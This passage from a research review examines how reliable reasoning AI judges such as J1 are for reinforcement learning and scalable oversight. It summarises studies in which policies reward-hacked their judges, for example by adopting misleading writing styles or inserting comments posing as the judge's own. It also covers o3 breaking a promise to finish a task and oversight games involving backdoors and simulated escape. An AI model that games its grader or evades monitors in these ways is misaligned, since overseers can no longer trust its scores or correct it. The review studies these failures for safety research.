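Liu, Yu and colleagues at Yale and Meta ran the kind of test that RLLM lacks in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Saha was not involved. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold-standard" judge to score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, some with written reasoning and some without. The small judges supplied the reward for policies learning to follow open-ended instructions, while the gold-standard judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 other instructions. If the small judge's scores rise while the gold-standard scores fall, the policy is exploiting the small judge.

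Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained with, while their scores from the gold-standard judge kept falling. Larger judges only delayed the decline. KL penalties with weights up to 0.1, a hundred times the weight used in RLLM, did not prevent it. Giving the judge a marking scheme that the gold-standard judge had written for each instruction did not help either.

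Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4B and 8B parameters still hacked the reward. They learned a way of writing that misled the judges into giving poor answers high scores, and one policy used it consistently across the 100 or so examples that the researchers inspected. It also misled the gold-standard judge, even after the researchers rewrote that judge's instructions to warn against it. Because both sets of scores rose together, comparing them, which was how the study measured hacking, could not reveal the problem.

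It also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B, by then an old and weak model, scored 89.6, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. Policies built on two other models scored much lower, so the result depends on the starting model. Still, this one policy is enough to show that a high score from a strong, independent judge can be worthless.

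In the study, policies trained with judges that reasoned at greater length scored better with the gold-standard judge, and policies trained with judges that wrote only about 43 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning hacked the reward more severely. But the policies had learned to fool the gold-standard judge, so higher scores may not mean better answers.

### How far does this apply to J1?

The judges that appeared to stop the hacking were trained differently from J1. Liu and colleagues first taught them to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning. The imitation may be why the same answers fooled both these judges and the gold-standard judge, since a judge that copies another's reasoning could also copy its weaknesses.

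J1 is trained with reinforcement learning alone, and Liu and colleagues also tested judges trained this way. Without the imitation stage, their 8B judge agreed somewhat less with the gold-standard judge (86.0 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement), and their 4B judge only slightly less. Policies trained with these judges still hacked them in the ordinary way, getting high scores from the training judge and low ones from the gold-standard judge. In general, a judge's agreement with the gold standard was a poor guide to whether policies would hack it. A 14B judge without reasoning reached 87.8 agreement, above the 85.9 of the 4B reasoning judge trained with both stages, and the policies trained with it still hacked it.

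This counts against the idea that J1-style reasoning is enough to prevent reward hacking, but there are several reasons not to apply it directly to RLLM. RLLM's trained judge is four to eight times as large. It also learned from the policy's own answers, while Liu and colleagues used answers from other models, which RLLM found much less useful. And it judges whether mathematical answers are correct, which leaves less room for persuasion than judging an essay.

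RLLM also trained its policies less. It used at most 1,000 steps of 256 answers each, whereas Liu and colleagues used up to 1,200 steps with much larger batches, and their policies' gold-standard scores rose sharply only after 700 steps or more. If RLLM's policies didn't hack their judge, they may just not have trained long enough to learn how.

The open-ended results in RLLM are the hardest to interpret because they rely on Arena-Hard and GPT-4.1, the same benchmark and judge that the Llama policy fooled. There is no sign that RLLM's policies did anything similar, and their 14.7% win rate on creative writing is far below 89.6%, but the scores alone can't rule it out. Whitehouse and colleagues left on-policy judge training for open-ended tasks to future work, so the most relevant experiment is still missing. That experiment would involve training a large J1 judge on the policy's own answers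 to open-ended requests and having people read what the policy writes after long training.

### Other limits on the reward

If no grader is entirely safe, another approach is to limit how much a policy can gain by fooling it. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which Saha also co-authored, combines a rule-based checker with a scalar reward model. The two have opposite weaknesses. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check, one widely used checker accepted 38.6% of the correct answers and 1.6% of the wrong ones. A reward model with a low pass mark accepted 91.7% of the correct answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones.

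The method uses the checker to divide the answers to each problem into two groups and the reward model to rank them within each group. Answers that fail the check get a reward between −α and α, and answers that pass get one between 1 − β and 1 + β. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) If α and β are small, the bands don't overlap, so an answer that fails always gets a lower reward than one that passes. On hard-to-verify tasks, a policy trained this way scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for the checker alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone.

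The protection is weaker when every answer to a problem fails the check, because the policy can then learn only from the reward model's ranking. Narrowing the band would not by itself reduce the ranking's effect, since GRPO divides rewards by their spread. The method also needs reference answers, so it can't help with essays or advice. Tao and colleagues used a scalar reward model for the ranking. A reasoning judge could replace it and might make fewer mistakes where the checker doesn't help.

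Even a grader that makes no mistakes in training can't distinguish a policy that aims to do the task well from one that aims to please the grader, because both behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained copies of a model on invented documents saying that its grader rewards one thing and its developers want a conflicting one, then trained other copies with the two preferences swapped. The more the model's behaviour follows the preference attributed to the grader, the more it is seeking reward.

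They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The study didn't compare reasoning judges with other graders, so it doesn't show whether a J1 judge would strengthen or weaken this tendency. But a policy could score perfectly with an accurate judge and still behave quite differently once it believed the judge rewarded something else.

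## How far can the verdicts be trusted when the judged model is the stronger one?

Even on questions with known answers, the best J1 judge is wrong in both presentation orders on about one pair of responses in seven. Nobody has measured how well it judges work that people can't check, so the case for trusting it there depends on arguments and on studies of other judges.

### Errors on tasks that people can check

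Whitehouse and colleagues measured position bias on PPE Correctness, the part of PPE whose answers are known to be right or wrong. Their 70B pairwise judge was right on 72.9% of pairs with the answers in one order and 72.3% in the other, but on only 61.2% in both orders. It was therefore right in at least one order on 72.9 + 72.3 − 61.2 = 84.0% of pairs, and wrong in both on the other 16.0%. The pointwise judge was right on 65.0% of pairs, gave both answers the same score on 13.7%, and was wrong on the remaining 21.3%.

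The same arithmetic works for the other judges. The figures for the Qwen judge come from Whitehouse and colleagues' conference poster.

| Judge | Right (%) | Right in one order only, or tied (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-8B, pairwise | 39.1 | 39.4 | 21.5 |
| J1-Llama-8B, pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.8 | 27.3 |
| J1-Llama-70B, pairwise | 61.2 | 22.8 | 16.0 |
| J1-Llama-70B, pointwise | 65.0 | 13.7 | 21.3 |
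| J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask, pairwise | 67.0 | 19.0 | 14.0 |
| J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask, pointwise | 70.6 | 10.5 | 18.9 |

A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. The consistency reward raised the share of pairs the 8B judge got right in both orders by 4.8 points, but it also raised the share it got wrong in both orders by 5.8 points.

The inconsistent verdicts in the middle column are the least worrying for oversight, because a supervisor can run the judge in both orders and send the pairs on which it disagrees with itself to a person. Nothing flags a wrong verdict that stays the same in both orders. The pointwise judges have better position-consistent accuracy, but they therefore also give more wrong verdicts without any warning. Asking the judge repeatedly doesn't help much either, since taking the majority of 32 verdicts raised the 70B judge's overall PPE score only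 from 69.6 to 70.4.

The Branch-Solve-Merge paper tests self-preference only narrowly. Saha and colleagues took the pairs in which GPT-4 had written one of the answers and had GPT-4 judge them. Branch-Solve-Merge raised its agreement with people from 0.51 to 0.54. They present this as a reduction in self-preference but acknowledge that the test doesn't necessarily measure the bias. A judge can agree with people more often and still favour its own answer whenever it errs. They also say they didn't evaluate safety, so the paper gives no evidence on whether the method helps a judge recognise a harmful answer.

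J1 has a smaller problem of this kind. Whitehouse and colleagues chose which version of a judge to report by its accuracy on RewardBench, one of their five reported benchmarks. That could inflate the RewardBench score, but it doesn't explain J1's lead, because J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask averages about 77.7 on the other four benchmarks, against 75.2 for o3 and 75.4 for DeepSeek-R1.

### Where do the correct labels come from?

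These tests and the judges' training both require knowing in advance which answer is better. EvalPlanner and J1 train on mathematics problems with known answers, and on pairs in which one answer responds to an altered instruction. RLLM uses a stronger model that has the reference answers. Scalable oversight, however, is for cases where there is no known answer and no stronger model.

Altered instructions make it possible to label answers without knowing the answer to the original instruction, but they teach the judge only to reject answers that miss the point, not to find flaws that the model writing the answer couldn't see. Suppose the instruction asks for the design of an experiment that no available reviewer can assess. A model writes one design for that experiment and another for a slightly different one, and the first is labeled "better". The label is probably right, but only because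 the second design is for the wrong experiment. It would be the same if the first design had a hidden flaw.

So it's true that these judges can train without human labels, but this saves human labour more than it replaces human knowledge.

### Is judging easier than producing?

The main reason to expect a weaker judge to work is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured this on competitive programming and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems could tell whether their own answers were right 76–91% of the time. This gap overstates how much easier checking is, because a checker that approved every answer would already be right about 60–74% of the time.

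A judge's ability to check an answer also depends partly on its ability to solve the problem. In the J1 trace about sums of subsets, the judge began by solving the problem itself, which it couldn't have done if the problem had been too hard for it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for solutions to difficult science problems that reached the right answer but avoided the analysis the problem was meant to test. The AI judges missed such shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves, and these misses made up most of their remaining errors.

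Reading the stronger model's reasoning may not help a weaker judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that a reasoning chain can persuade a judge instead of giving it something to verify. It also argues that assessing the chain usually takes more ability than assessing the final answer, because the judge has to follow every step.

Splitting the judgment into criteria might make it manageable. A person who can't assess a whole research report may still be able to check whether it uses the data it cites, and scoring criteria separately made Branch-Solve-Merge's verdicts more stable. But an answer can pass every separate check and still fail as a whole. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* gives the example of bisection, a numerical search that repeatedly halves an interval. A bisection can be correct at every step yet skip all the analysis that the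 problem was testing. When the researchers used a step-by-step checker to detect shortcuts, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged were shortcuts. Someone also has to choose the criteria, and a judge that doesn't understand a problem may well leave out the one that matters.

### Can people audit the judge's reasoning?

People who can't check an answer may still be able to check the judge's argument about it. J1's training does little to make that argument reliable, because it rewards only the verdict and so reinforces bad arguments that reach the right verdict. Such arguments can't be rare, since a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. Sound reasoning should still be reinforced more on average, because it leads to the right verdict more often.

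*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether judges' explanations depend on the evidence. The judges compared two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by older software that extracts sentences. The researchers changed only the labels on the summaries, using no labels, true labels, swapped labels, or a badge that looked credible but carried no information. Both verdicts and explanations shifted substantially with the labels. One measure tracks how much the explanation changed when the verdict stayed the same. If a judge gives two different justifications for one verdict on the same evidence, it's hard to see how both could be the real reason.

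The problem was much smaller when the judge had to write notes on each criterion, with passages from the source, and could not edit them before scoring. EvalPlanner also writes a plan before it judges, but the plan contains criteria rather than evidence, so it restricts the later argument less.

Tapwal and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which reasoning models often used a hint to reach an answer but seldom mentioned doing so. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) responds to such results by arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems fair, since any explanation leaves things out, but an unmentioned influence on the verdict may be exactly what a supervisor needs to find.

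Even measuring this takes a judge. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used gpt-oss-20b to detect traces in which the model credited the hint. In a sample that people had also labelled, the model had done so in only 36% of the traces gpt-oss-20b flagged, compared with 80% of those GPT-4o flagged.

Written reasoning affects the verdict in most judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges had to give verdicts without explaining them, and most became less consistent. On difficult comparisons, though, a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, did as well or slightly better without written reasoning. For these models, the reasoning may be more a commentary on the verdict than its cause, and a supervisor would most want strong models for difficult cases.

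### What happens when the judge is weaker?

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* directly tests a lone, weaker judge. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which the researchers left unchanged. The policy's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems started slightly below the judge's 66.7% and soon passed it. As training continued, the reward kept rising, but the policy's accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to correctness.

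The policy had learned, among other tricks, to insert comments that posed as the judge's own. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, so an auditor tracking their length would at least have had a warning. The judge failed even though it reasoned before deciding, but it had no J1-style training. Showing it two solutions side by side made the hacking faster, which is a bad sign for using pairwise judges as a source of reward.

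It's less clear that the difference in capability is what makes a judge vulnerable. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen policies on school mathematics against various judges that answered only yes or no. A 3B judge went from accepting 57% of the smaller policy's answers to accepting 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A 7B judge accepted a solution by the larger policy that ended with the incorrect sum 5 + 8 + 28 = 31.

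Wang then compared 12 pairings of policy and judge. Policies fooled their judges less thoroughly when the judges were initially better at telling right answers from wrong (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the judge's advantage over the policy was weaker (−0.30). If the judge's initial skill matters more, work like J1 that improves judges would help even against a policy that improves too. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy.

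Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how large a gap oversight can survive. They treat it as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. The Guard's chance of winning follows the formula for chess ratings:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G and E_H are the two players' ratings at that game, calculated from matches between many models. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

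In the debate game, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at beating the judge. Two other question sets gave similar results. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, general ability made little difference to either side.

Engels and colleagues used these curves to model a chain in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step must succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time give a 51% chance overall. For a total gap of 400 rating points, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI.

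Debate had the highest rate of the four games, but 51.7% is not reassuring, because a judge that chose between the two sides by coin toss would win half its debates. The estimate also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but two strong models might cooperate to deceive the judge. In all four games, the rates fall further as the supervised model gets stronger.

### Shared errors

A single rating for ability hides something important, which is whether the judge and the judged model make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this with

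κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how much two models agree on multiple-choice questions, weighted by the probability each gives to every option, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement can be high just because both models are accurate. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and the maximum is 1.

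In one study, nine AI judges without an answer key marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that correlation reflects the models' accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Llama was actually more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. This is a reason for caution about RLLM's main set-up, in which a Qwen judge rewards a Qwen policy.

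Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. These results are correlations, so they don't show what would happen if a judge became less similar to the model it judges without getting worse.

More hopefully, the same paper reports that stronger models trained on labels from weaker ones gained 7.4 points in accuracy on average and ended 3.3 points above their supervisors. The gains were larger when the two models' mistakes had less in common. A weaker supervisor can therefore be useful, particularly if it has knowledge that the stronger model lacks.

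Using a panel of judges is an obvious response to individual errors, but shared errors limit what a panel can add. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they're worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine, which makes the panel worth 2.18 judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

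Using judges from different companies may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, which suggests that mixing developers would help. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied judges comparing answers, found about as much correlation between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider.

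### Would debate or critique do better than a lone judge?

In debate and critique, another model points out flaws that a lone judge would have to find itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, adding a critic rewarded for defeating the solution kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. It raised the policy's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training with known answers. The critic needed a word limit because without one it won by writing at length.

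Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique provides nearly all the benefit when a judge is labelling answers. Debate made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong in three of five model pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's claims. When gpt-oss-20b judged without a critic, it had done its own checking for 67–82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, that share fell to 16–31%.

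Debate may help people more reliably than it helps weaker models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Hearing from a single adviser that argued for an assigned answer didn't help. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance.

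The best format may also depend on how strong the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two advisers work through their disagreement instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average but made stronger ones slightly worse.

A J1 judge could act as the critic and leave the verdict to a person. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. But J1's training rewards the judge for being right, not for helping someone else see why, and a model can be good at the first without being good at the second. When the debate researchers trained a critic on known answers, it learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to convince a weaker judge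 of the truth.
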